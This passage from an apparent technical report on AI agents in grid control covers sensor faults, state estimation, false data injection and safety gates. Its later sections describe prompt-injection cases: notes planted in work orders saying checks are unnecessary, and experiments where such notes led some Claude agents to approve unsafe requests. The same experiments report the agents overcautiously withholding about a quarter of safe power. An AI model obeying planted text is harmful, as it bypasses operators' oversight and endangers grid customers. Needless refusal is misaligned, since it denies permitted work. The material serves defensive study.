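A margin cannot protect against effects the model leaves out, and TwinGridShield's simplified model, DC power flow, leaves out voltage and reactive power. Under that model, the Spanish operators' decision to cut exports would have looked harmless because it reduced the load on the lines. The gate would need a full alternating-current model to detect the rise in voltage. With that model and the thousands of connection points in a real grid, the check would take longer than it did on the test grid. Rafy also tested only single actions, not plans with several steps.

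### A learned controller behind a shield

A gate that checks a trained control policy is often called a shield. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses one that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if a line would exceed its limit. In the hierarchical version, the policy chooses among a few broad actions, and a lower layer checks them and carries them out.

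Malik disconnected a line on a small simulated grid and ran each controller 20 times for up to 200 steps. A loading of 1.00 means a line is at its limit.

| Controller | Average steps before failure or the time limit | Average peak line loading | Average proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

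The shield roughly tripled how long the ordinary policy kept the grid running. Yet peak loading still averaged 14% above the limit, although the shield was supposed to prevent such overloads. This is probably because a shield can reject a harmful action without having a good one to replace it. According to Malik's appendix, the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, so a line already overloaded by the outage stays overloaded. The shield also looks only one step ahead, so it misses overloads that develop later.

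The hierarchical policy did much better and hardly needed the shield, so most of its success seems to come from better proposals. On a larger grid that the policies had not trained on, the shield made little difference. The ordinary policy without a shield lasted all 200 steps with a peak loading of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the hierarchical policy with a shield.

These figures may be unreliable. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its charts, and its main text says the shield searches for the nearest safe action, which conflicts with the appendix. It also gives the larger grid 118 connection points in one place and 59 lines in another, too few to connect them all. Still, the overloads that occurred with the shield in use illustrate a problem that TwinGridShield shares, since it also takes no action on the grid when it rejects a command.

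If line A fails and the gate rejects whatever the policy proposes, a company could have the gate trigger the remedial action scheme that disconnects northern generation and southern factories. This would be better than doing nothing, because engineers would have studied the response in advance and it would not depend on the policy finding a safe action in time.

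## Faulty sensors

The agent that proposes an action and the gate or person that checks it often rely on the same measurements, so one faulty sensor can defeat several safeguards at once.

### What a fault looks like to the agent

An AI agent can't inspect a meter. It receives a number with a name, a unit and usually a time, and each kind of fault shows up differently in these data. In the table, the actual flow on line B is 540 MW.

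| Fault | What the agent receives | What can reveal the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | No value, or a zero that some program has filled in | An empty field is obvious, but a false zero shows up only against other meters |
| Frozen | 330 MW, the flow before line A failed, at every poll | Real flows fluctuate, though some devices report only larger changes |
| Drifting | A value that moves another megawatt away from the true flow each week | Comparison with other meters over months |
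| Biased | 495 MW, and 45 MW too little at any other time | Other meters, or a calibration |
| Delayed | The true flow of three minutes ago | The time of measurement, if the device records it |
| Mislabelled | Another line's flow, or line B's flow with the wrong sign | The network model, or a check of the wiring |

A sensor reading wrongly recorded as zero does more harm than a missing one. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) explains that missing data removes a constraint from the calculation, while a failed remote unit that records a zero adds a badly wrong one. The software that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid model therefore records missing measurements as missing. If a simulation finds no solution, the software reports the result as unavailable, not as "zero violations".

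Some programs fill a gap in sensor readings by repeating the last good value, which produces a frozen reading. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with data centres, warns against doing this silently. If software treats an optical link as healthy because its alarm feed has stopped, it may send traffic over a failing link and cause an outage.

A command can also be mistaken for a measurement. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) describes a laboratory system in which the current that the agent has programmed does not count as an independent measurement of the current in the sample. Similarly, a record of an "open" command to breaker 27 does not show that the breaker opened.

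### State estimation and bad-data detection

For state estimation, engineers write the readings as

*z* = *h*(*x*) + *e*,

where *z* is the list of measurements, *x* is the unknown state (mainly the voltages), *h*(*x*) gives the readings that perfect meters would show in that state, and *e* is the list of errors. The usual method, weighted least squares, chooses the state *x̂* that minimises

*J*(*x*) = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*))² / σᵢ²,

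where σᵢ is the standard error of meter *i*. Dividing by σᵢ² gives accurate meters more weight.

Bad-data detection then tests whether the best fit matches the measurements closely enough. If all the meters work and their errors are independent and normally distributed, *J*(*x̂*) follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of measurements and *n* the number of unknowns. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes a procedure in which software compares *J*(*x̂*) with a threshold that good data would rarely exceed. If *J*(*x̂*) is above the threshold, at least one reading is probably bad.

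To find which one, the software computes a normalised residual for each meter:

*r*ᵢ = |*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x̂*)| / √Ωᵢᵢ, with Ω = *R* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ.

Here *R* holds the variances of the meters, and *H* describes how much each reading changes with each unknown. Dividing by √Ωᵢᵢ corrects for differences in how strongly each meter pulls the fit towards its own reading. If the largest normalised residual exceeds a threshold, commonly 3, the software flags that meter as suspect. It removes the reading and repeats the calculation until no bad data remain, as *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) describes. It can instead subtract the estimated error and keep the reading, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) mentions.

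Suppose a substation has three lines and no customers. Meters show 100 MW flowing in on the north line, and 60 MW and 70 MW flowing out on the east and west lines. Each meter has a standard error of 2 MW. Inflow should equal outflow, but the readings differ by 30 MW. The standard error of that difference is √(2² + 2² + 2²) = 3.46 MW, so 30 MW is about 8.7 standard errors. Ordinary meter error almost never produces a gap this large, so something is wrong.

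The readings don't show which meter is at fault. There are three measurements and two unknowns (the outgoing flows), which leaves one degree of freedom. Least squares spreads the mismatch evenly across the meters and estimates 110 MW in, and 50 and 60 MW out, so if only one meter is wrong, the estimates for all three lines are wrong. *J* is 3 × (10/2)² = 75, far above the 5% limit of 3.84, but all three meters have the same normalised residual of 8.7.

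A further meter at the far end of the west line reads 40 MW (ignoring losses). The software fits all four readings again:

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North line | 100 | 106 | −6 | 4.7 |
| East line | 60 | 54 | +6 | 4.7 |
| West line, near end | 70 | 52 | +18 | 11.6 |
| West line, far end | 40 | 52 | −12 | 7.7 |

All four residuals exceed 3 because the bad reading distorts the whole fit, so the software removes only the worst reading before it recalculates. Without the 70 MW reading, the other three agree exactly, with 100 MW flowing in and 60 and 40 MW flowing out.

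The position of the extra meter matters. If it had also read 70 MW, it would have ruled out the west line, but the north and east meters would have tied at 9.5, so either could have been faulty.

These tests need spare measurements. If the substation had only the east and west meters, the software would fit any two readings perfectly, and here it would report an inflow of 130 MW. Small errors can also go undetected. With the original three meters, the mismatch must exceed 10.4 MW to cross the threshold of 3, so a meter could drift by several megawatts unnoticed. A wrong breaker position in the network model can make good readings look bad, and several falsified readings can pass both tests if they agree with each other.

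### Voting and shared causes

When a quantity is important enough, engineers install several sensors to measure it. Software can detect a disagreement between two sensors but can't determine which is correct. With three, it can take the middle value, so a single wrong reading has little effect, however large the error.

If three sensors each fail independently 1% of the time, a majority vote among them fails about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³), because at least two must fail together. If ice, a common power supply or the same calibration mistake also disables all three 0.1% of the time, the vote fails about 0.13% of the time, more than four times as often. Adding more identical sensors would not bring that below 0.1%. Sensors with the same fault may also give the same wrong reading, and then the vote gives no warning and can even discard the one correct reading.

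Sensors that work in different ways, in different places and on different power supplies protect against failures with a shared cause. The same applies to software. Three language models that read the same state estimate do not provide three independent checks of the flow on a line.

### The 2003 blackout: nobody knew the tools had stopped

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* traces part of the cause to the control room of FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron in Ohio. Its alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 without alerting the operators. The company's meters and remote controls mostly kept working, so correct data were available on other screens, but the operators took the absence of alarms to mean nothing had changed.

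The main server failed at 14:41. The alarm software, still stalled, moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds could take 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. A neighbouring company had already called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report, which did not match what his own tools showed. Three major lines touched overgrown trees and failed between 15:05 and 15:41, although none was loaded beyond its rating.

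MISO, the regional coordinator, could have warned FirstEnergy, but its state estimator was also not working. At 12:15 it produced a poor fit because the network model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs to investigate, corrected the model, and went to lunch without switching them back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed because another line had the wrong status. A MISO operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, which delayed the repair by another 20 minutes. The tools were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

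FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. An AI agent reading the alarm list that afternoon would have found no new alarms after 14:14 and could have told the operators that the grid was operating normally. An agent therefore needs regular proof that each data source is working, such as a test message every minute, before it treats a lack of alarms as evidence that nothing is wrong.

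### The Boeing 737 MAX: automatic action on one sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft carried two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the left sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The crash killed all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157.

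Comparing the Lion Air aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could have prevented the MCAS activation. It would not have shown which sensor was wrong, but it would have shown that MCAS had no sound basis for acting, and MCAS could safely do nothing. Boeing's revised software makes this comparison and keeps MCAS inactive if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. A grid agent often has no safe default like this because doing nothing can also cause harm.

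### Air France 447: a sudden handover

The computers on Air France 447 compared readings from three sets of speed probes. Over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The French investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 report that the surprised crew never worked out what was happening. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The speed readings became valid again within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

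The stall warning added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response to a stall.

Disconnecting kept the autopilot from following false speed readings, but it left the crew to work out a safe response on their own. They could have kept the aircraft flying by holding a known nose angle and engine thrust, neither of which depended on the blocked probes. An agent that withdraws because of bad data should tell the operator which readings it has stopped using, which are still sound, and what she can safely do in the meantime.

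### Tests with missing and wrong data

Language-model agents handle an obvious failure much better than a plausible wrong answer. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agents on general tasks and altered one tool's response at a time, with ten scenarios for each fault. The agents passed an average of 9.4 scenarios when the tool returned an explicit error, 5.0 when the data were out of date, 5.2 when the data were contradictory, and 4.2 when the response was empty. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the response included the year.

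Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's success on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. On out-of-date data, no remedy raised its success above 3 or 4 in 10, since a second request still returns an outdated value. The researchers wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and describe the results as a hypothesis, and none of the tasks involved a grid.

Mylonas and colleagues tested an agent on the Greek grid model by asking it for data from periods with no measurements. The agent handled 47 of 50 runs correctly with a governance layer, which applies checks outside the language model, but the same model invented values in all 30 runs without it. The layer replaces an answer with a notice of incomplete data if fewer than half of the expected samples exist. A series with 60% of its samples would still pass, though it could lack the hour of peak demand.

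Traffic signals on fixed timing, which use no sensors, can outperform adaptive signals with broken sensors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, simulated signals in two Chinese cities and disabled the detectors for two of the four directions at each junction. All three adaptive controllers then did worse than fixed timing in all five data sets. In one data set from Hangzhou, the average journey took 1,187 seconds with one adaptive controller and 496 with fixed timing. The simulation replaced the missing readings with zeros, so the controller would have registered a road full of waiting cars as empty.

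The researchers' own software reconstructs the missing readings before they reach the controller. With it, the adaptive controllers beat fixed timing in 9 of the 15 combinations of controller and data set. Fixed timing was still better in the other six. The method also relies on another system to detect the fault first.

*FLARE* (2026) tests language-model agents that restore power on a local grid after a fault. In its "stale" setting, only 35% of the connection points report to SCADA, a fifth of the fault indicators are wrong, and the data are labelled as 45 minutes old. The readings actually come from the grid's current state, so the setting can show whether an agent responds to the label, but not how much harm outdated readings would do. A strength of the design is that agents can inspect a location or read a fault indicator before they operate a switch.

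*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) alters the generation, demand and flow readings given to an agent that relieves overloads in a simulated grid, and maps where on the grid the agent is most vulnerable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports that the signal controller reduced delays by 11% to 31% at a simulated junction, but leaves imperfect data and sensor failures to future research.

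### When to withhold a proposal

The accidents and tests suggest four rules for an agent that proposes actions.

**Every value should carry its age and quality.** Age should be counted from the moment of measurement, and the quality label should distinguish measured values from estimated, reconstructed or manually entered ones. The acceptable age depends on how fast the quantity changes. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* gives the example of a grid's carbon emissions, which can cross a company's limit within minutes, so a 15-minute-old reading may lead to the wrong decision. When a value is too old, the screen should indicate this. The laboratory system's dashboard replaces old numbers with "telemetry unverified" and "estimate withheld".

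Each proposal should come with a list of the measurements it depends on. Asking the language model for this list is not reliable, because its explanation may not match what produced the proposal. Conventional software can test the dependence by removing one reading at a time, repeating the state estimation, and checking whether the proposal still works. This applies the N-1 rule to meters. The software should also remove all the readings from one substation together, since they often share a remote terminal unit and can fail together.

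**An agent should withhold a proposal if a plausible sensor fault would reverse it.** A fault reverses a proposal if, with the reading corrected, the action would leave the grid or its customers worse off than doing nothing. An action that would only be unnecessary and slightly expensive does not count. Because some fault can be imagined for every meter, the agent should treat a fault as plausible only on reasonable grounds, such as a failed statistical test, an old reading, a disagreement between two meters, or a single meter with nothing to check it against.

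An agent that suspects a faulty meter should name a check that would settle the matter, such as comparing the flows at the southern substation, because "Data quality is low" gives the dispatcher nothing to act on. The check must not rely on the suspect meter.

On a part of the grid with few meters, almost every proposal depends on a reading that nothing else can confirm. An agent that strictly withheld proposals based on unconfirmed readings would often make no proposal there. The company would then have to install more meters or accept that the agent is of little use in that area.

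### A doubtful reading on line B

Line B in the overloaded-line case has a meter at each end. At 18:01 the northern meter reads 540 MW and the southern one 495 MW. Each has a standard error of 5 MW, and losses on the line are negligible. The 45 MW gap is 6.4 times the standard error of the difference between the readings, so at least one meter is faulty. The line is 40 MW over its 500 MW limit if the northern meter is right, but within the limit if the southern one is.

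The disagreement drops the agent to level 1, analysis only, but it can still show the dispatcher what each remedy would do in both cases:

| Remedy | If line B carries 540 MW | If line B carries 495 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 100 MW of generation | Flow falls to 500 MW | Flow falls to 455 MW, at unnecessary cost |
| Open breaker 27 | Flow falls to 480 MW | The town depends on a single line for no benefit |
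| Disconnect 100 MW of customers | Flow falls to 500 MW | Households lose power for no benefit |
| Do nothing | The line may fail after 18:15 | No harm |

If the northern meter were faulty, the agent would no longer propose opening the breaker or disconnecting customers, so it withholds both proposals. It would propose shifting generation either way.

A network model's prediction can't independently confirm a meter's reading if it relies on that meter's earlier readings. Before the failure, line A carried 350 MW and the northern meter on line B read 330 MW. The model predicts that 60% of line A's flow, or 210 MW, moves to line B, for a total of 540 MW. This seems to confirm the northern meter's current reading, but the prediction uses the 330 MW from that same meter. If the meter has been reading 45 MW too high for months, the true flow on line B was 285 MW before the failure and is 495 MW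 now.

The power balance at the southern substation avoids this problem. Meters on the other lines there show 620 MW leaving and 80 MW arriving, so line B must be delivering 540 MW, and its southern meter is the faulty one. These readings may pass through the same remote unit as the suspect meter, so the agent should also confirm that the unit recorded them after line A failed.

If the dispatcher has no answer by 18:05, the deadline for the generation shift, she can tell the power plants to start it anyway. If the check then shows at 18:07 that line B carries only 495 MW, she needs to reverse just 20 MW.

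## False data and planted instructions

A faulty meter's readings usually conflict with those of nearby meters, which is how software detects the fault. An attacker who controls several meters can choose false values that are consistent with one another. An attacker can also plant instructions in text the AI agent reads, without tampering with any meters.

In false data injection, an attacker alters measurements so that the estimated state of the grid is wrong. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, such as a work order or a shift note, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. In the overloaded-line case, an attacker could make line B appear to carry 480 MW, and the agent would find no overload to fix. Or the attacker could leave the correct reading of 540 MW in place and plant a maintenance note saying that overloads on line B are part of a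 test and need no response.

Some attacks share features of both. If an attacker types a false limit of 600 MW for line B into an equipment document, the agent receives it as text, but it works like a false measurement. It contains no instruction, so the way to catch it is to compare it with another source.

### False readings that pass the tests

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can change the estimated state without changing the residuals that bad-data detection examines. They used the simplified DC power flow model, in which the readings depend linearly on the state:

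*z* = *Hx* + *e*.

The matrix *H* depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by an error *c*, and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best fit moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*, and the residuals become

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*.

The added error cancels out, so the false readings pass the tests whenever the true ones would have, and a stricter threshold would reject both equally often.

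The false readings pass the tests because they describe a state that the grid could be in. In the earlier example of the three-line substation, 100 MW flows in on the north line, and 60 MW and 40 MW flow out on the east and west lines. An attacker who changes only the east reading to 40 MW creates a mismatch of 20 MW, which the tests would catch. If the attacker also changes the north reading to 80 MW, inflow equals outflow again, and the east line appears to carry a third less than it does.

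Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker must know the layout of the network, which is generally hard to obtain, and must alter several readings in a coordinated way before the state estimation runs. But on a simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, the attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases to shift one chosen variable by a chosen amount. The proof covers only the linear model, so the cancellation is approximate under the full equations of alternating current.

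Protecting some of the meters can make the attack impossible. If only the north meter were protected, the attacker in the substation example could still raise one outgoing reading and lower the other by the same amount. If any two of the three meters were protected, any false reading on the third would be inconsistent with the other two.

### False positions in the air

Aircraft that use satellite navigation face an attack similar to false data injection, called spoofing. An attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a false position or time. Jamming drowns out the real signals and leaves the receiver with no position, which is more like a missing measurement.

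EASA (2026) lists 49 flight information regions, the blocks that make up the world's airspace, as the main ones affected by jamming or spoofing in the 30 days to 25 November 2026, including Warsaw, Helsinki, Delhi and Bangkok. In an earlier report to the UN's aviation body, Sweden and five neighbouring countries counted nearly 123,000 disrupted flights from January to April 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025). Neither figure separates jamming from spoofing.

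A spoofed signal can mislead many instruments at once, because the receiver passes its position and time to other systems on board. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes maps that shift by miles, clocks that go wrong, and ground-proximity warnings to pull up when the aircraft is at a safe altitude. Some pilots have to silence these warnings. The head of the international pilots' federation fears that crews will stop trusting them, which would leave crews less protected when a warning is real.

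The controller on the ground may not be able to correct the error, because aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position to air traffic control, and a controller who relies on those broadcasts sees the same false position as the pilot. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) warns that interference corrupts navigation, surveillance and communication data together. In very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that calibrate ground-based beacons, which pilots need as a backup when satellite navigation fails.

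EASA looks for spoofing by checking whether an aircraft's successive positions imply a physically impossible speed. This check has the same weakness as the residual tests, because a false track that moves at a believable speed would pass.

### When the agent and its checker share evidence

Shared evidence is data that both the proposer and the checker of an action rely on, so that one error misleads both. In the overloaded-line case, the agent, the action gate and the dispatcher's screen may all take the flow on line B from the same state estimate. If an attacker lowers that estimate to 480 MW, all three will show no overload, but their matching results don't confirm the estimate because they all depend on it.

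*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how severe this problem can be on one simulated feeder, a local network that delivers power to customers. The feeder has 123 connection points and 26 solar installations. Its voltage rises when the solar plants export more power, so the operator caps their exports to keep the voltage below 105% of its nominal value. In each test, a gate had to approve or reject a request from two to five capped plants to export more.

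Xia ran 1,654 such requests, about half of them unsafe, and set them close to the voltage limit to make the decisions hard. One model represented the real grid and determined whether each request was safe. The gates had no access to that model and used a separate one built from the company's records. The experiment could therefore reveal errors in a gate's model of the grid, unlike the main TwinGridShield test, in which one model both labelled and checked the actions.

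The ordinary gate estimated the present state, predicted the voltages after the change, and approved the request if those voltages stayed within the limit and the bad-data tests passed. With untampered data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. When Xia simulated an attacker who knew the company's model and controlled all the measurements the solar plants reported, the ordinary gate approved 95% of 147 unsafe requests.

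The attack barely changed the results of the bad-data tests. In the median case of one version, the measure of misfit rose by 0.9, but an alarm required a rise of about 30. Few other meters on the feeder measured the quantities that the solar plants reported, so there was little data to contradict those reports.

Half of the requests were unsafe. With accurate data, about 3% of the requests the gate approved were unsafe. Under attack, that share rose to about 49%, assuming the gate still approved 97% of the safe requests. The gate's approval was then almost no evidence that a request was safe, even though its software worked as designed.

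### Checking with independent meters

Xia's alternative gate takes voltage readings from customers' smart meters, which reach the company by a channel the attacker does not control. At each of up to four meters, it checks one inequality:

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit.

Suppose the state estimate gives a voltage of 103.4% of nominal at one point, and the network model predicts that the extra exports will raise it by 1.2 percentage points. The ordinary gate adds the two figures to get 104.6% and approves the request. If the smart meter there reads 104.2%, the independent gate adds the same increase to get 105.4% and rejects the request.

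The check removes the estimated voltage from the decision, but it still depends on the meter and the predicted rise being accurate. If the meter reads 0.3 points too low and the model underestimates the rise by 0.1 points, the real voltage can end up 0.4 points over the limit. The guarantee also covers only locations with a meter reading. In the strictest version, the gate first carries out a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

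| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under hidden false data | Unsafe requests approved with a wrong phase label | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate, limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate, limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary gate that polls the solar plants again | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Independent meters | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
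| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

The independent gate's main drawback is that it rejects 22% of safe requests. All the safe requests in the experiment lay within 1% of the limit, and most of those rejected were the closest to it. Xia reports that the meter check almost never rejects requests further away, so a company could use it only for requests near the limit. Safety margins did much worse, because a margin wide enough to stop most of the attacks also stopped every safe request.

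A company might instead feed the smart-meter readings into its state estimation, as it would with any new meter. When Xia tuned both methods to reject about the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe ones, while the direct check approved 8%. The estimator fits all the readings together, so four genuine readings moved the estimate only about a sixth of the way back to the true value. Giving the solar plants' reports much less weight closed most of the gap, but the company would have to know in advance which channel to distrust.

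Xia then let the attacker choose false data to defeat each gate, and tested the attacks on new cases. At first, 87% of the unsafe requests got past the independent gate. Its meter readings were sound, but the network model calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar plants' own reports, which the attacker could falsify. Xia changed the calculation to start from the export caps the operator had set. After that, the adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests past the independent gate, compared with 78% for the estimator that used the same meters.

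Most of the remaining breaches were small. Of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, only 1.7% got through. But the attacker was limited to 18 prepared attacks, so a more inventive attacker might succeed more often. All the near-limit requests also came from one part of the feeder, and other networks could give different results.

The same inequality could protect the dispatcher's switching action. Suppose opening breaker 27 would add 40 MW to a weaker line with a 150 MW limit. If an independent meter on that line reads 120 MW, the total would be 160 MW, and the gate should block the command even if the state estimate shows ample spare capacity.

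### Wrong records

Shared evidence can be wrong even without an attacker. Xia also tested untampered data with mistakes in the company's records, and the most dangerous mistake was a wrong phase label. Power lines usually carry three alternating currents, called phases, and a small solar plant may connect to only one. If the records list the plant on the wrong phase, the network model predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place.

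With this mistake in the records, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The independent meters reduced this only to 28% because, although they didn't rely on the solar plants' data, the information about which phase each smart meter is on also came from the company's records. Adding the trial step reduced the figure to 12%, since the grid's actual response could show that the model was wrong.

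Other mistakes did less damage. When the records understated a line's impedance, unsafe approvals fell from 24% with the ordinary gate to 10% with the meters and trial step. When a solar plant's automatic voltage control was off but the records showed it on, the rate fell from 12% to 3%. The bad-data tests caught large mistakes, such as a wrong switch position, without the extra meters. In those cases the ordinary gate approved no unsafe requests, but it also rejected every safe one until someone corrected the record.

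### Text that an agent treats as an instruction

Nothing reliably separates a language model's instructions from the other text it reads. Rafy lists equipment descriptions, supplier documents, tickets and alarm notes as places where text could be planted in a control centre. Many of these come from people with no authority over the grid. A contractor is allowed to describe a repair but not to order a breaker opened, yet an agent reading the contractor's notes could treat such an order as valid.

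A gate like TwinGridShield can block a command that would overload a line, whatever text prompted it. But it cannot detect a command that stays within the limits and fails to serve the operator's purpose. Text planted in a work order could lead the agent to propose disconnecting factories when shifting generation would have been enough, and the gate would release the command once the dispatcher approved it. The text could also make the agent leave out a remedy or an alarm, leaving the gate no command to check. A dispatcher who checks the agent's reasons against that work order would be relying on the same planted text.

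In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) sent hostile messages to teams of language-model agents running a simulated nuclear control room. Between 8.7% and 12.1% of the attacks ended in the loss of a critical safety function. Added defences helped some models and hurt others.

### Claude agents and a compulsory check

Xia also put language-model agents in charge of the solar requests. The agents could run the state estimation, use the network model, read smart meters, try a partial change and submit a decision. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 handled 1,500 runs based on 150 cases. For comparison, a simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every unsafe request under the false-data attacks.

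The agents usually checked the meters without being told to, although Xia had expected them to fail in the same way. They did so in 89% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and noticed readings above the estimate. When the data was false but there was no planted note, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit. They were also cautious when nothing was wrong, releasing only 68% to 76% of the power that plants had safely requested, compared with 96% for the script combined with the independent gate.

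This habit weakened when Xia planted a message that appeared to come from the company that manages the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. Each model then received 29 unsafe requests along with false data. Haiku approved two in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong place, and Opus approved none. Three approvals are too few to rank the models, but they show that a sentence in a data field can weaken an agent's good habits. The independent gate blocked all three when Xia applied it to the same decisions.

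Putting the checking rules in the agents' instructions did not clearly reduce violations. With wrong phase labels and no such rules, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus caused 4, 1 and 0 violations in 23 unsafe requests each. With the rules, they caused 1, 4 and 2, but these differences could be due to chance. Some agents followed the written rules correctly and still approved unsafe requests, because rules short enough to fit in a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

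In a further trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the independent gate as a tool. In one version they were free to ignore it. In the other, the grid accepted a change only if the gate had issued a token for it, much like the approval tokens that tie a dispatcher's decision to one command. Each version included 164 unsafe requests per model, some with the planted note.

| Model | Used the checker when free to ignore it | Violations when free to ignore it | Violations when the check was compulsory |
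|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 93% of runs | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet | 100% of runs | 11 | 14 |

Making the check compulsory did not reduce violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. Both models already used the checker almost every time, so nearly all the violations were errors the checker had missed, mostly because of wrong phase labels.

The result is weaker evidence against compulsory checks than it may seem. A script that never called the checker caused 72 violations when the check was optional and none when it was compulsory, although the grid then accepted none of the script's requests. A compulsory check protects a company if the company switches to a less careful model or if someone writes a more persuasive note. Xia tested only one family of models and did not let the attacker adapt the note to the agents' behaviour.

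### Defences and what they cost

Independent channels give the strongest protection against false data, but adding more meters has diminishing returns. With one smart-meter reading per request, the independent gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under the original attack. With four readings it approved 3%, and with sixteen 0.2%. Rejections of safe requests rose from 11% to 37%, because each extra meter adds another chance that a small error will push a safe request over the limit. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% cut the share of unsafe requests approved by the meter check alone from 4.0% to 1.4%, and the share of safe requests it rejected from 36% to 9%.

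Reading smart meters on request takes minutes. That delay may be acceptable for a solar plant waiting to export more, but three minutes would use up most of the time before the dispatcher's 18:05 deadline for shifting generation. The company could instead collect independent readings continuously on its most important lines, but this would need more equipment and create more data traffic.

Aviation has to pay to keep older navigation systems as backups to satellites. EASA wants air traffic companies to keep ground beacons and instrument landing systems working, and airlines to train crews to check their position without satellites. EASA and EUROCONTROL expect interference with satellite navigation to persist for the foreseeable future and see no quick technical fix for every aircraft type. In November 2026, about fifty aircraft lost satellite navigation over the Netherlands for some twenty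 minutes, and seven bound for Schiphol airport landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). The cause was probably jamming, which crews can recognise more easily than a plausible false position.

Designers can defend against planted text by separating data from instructions outside the language model. In the software that Mylonas and colleagues built for the Greek grid model, the agent can output only a request to use a tool or a final answer. The governance layer checks each request as data and never runs it as code. The rule on where numbers may come from also helps, since planted text cannot make the language model display a different flow.

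A company can apply the same idea to documents. One program, with no access to tools, reads a work order and fills in fixed fields such as the equipment, the dates and whether a crew is on site. The agent that makes proposals receives only those fields, so an instruction planted in the work order does not reach it. The instruction could still make the reading program enter "no crew on site" when a crew is there, so someone has to check the fields against another source. This method also discards anything the fields do not cover, such as a technician's remark that a breaker has been slow to open.

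A company can protect its equipment from the agent by installing a one-way link, sometimes called a data diode, whose hardware carries signals only from the control network to the computers where the agent runs. As long as no other connection leads back, the agent can read measurements but cannot send commands, even if it is following planted instructions. The hardware thus enforces the recommend-only role.

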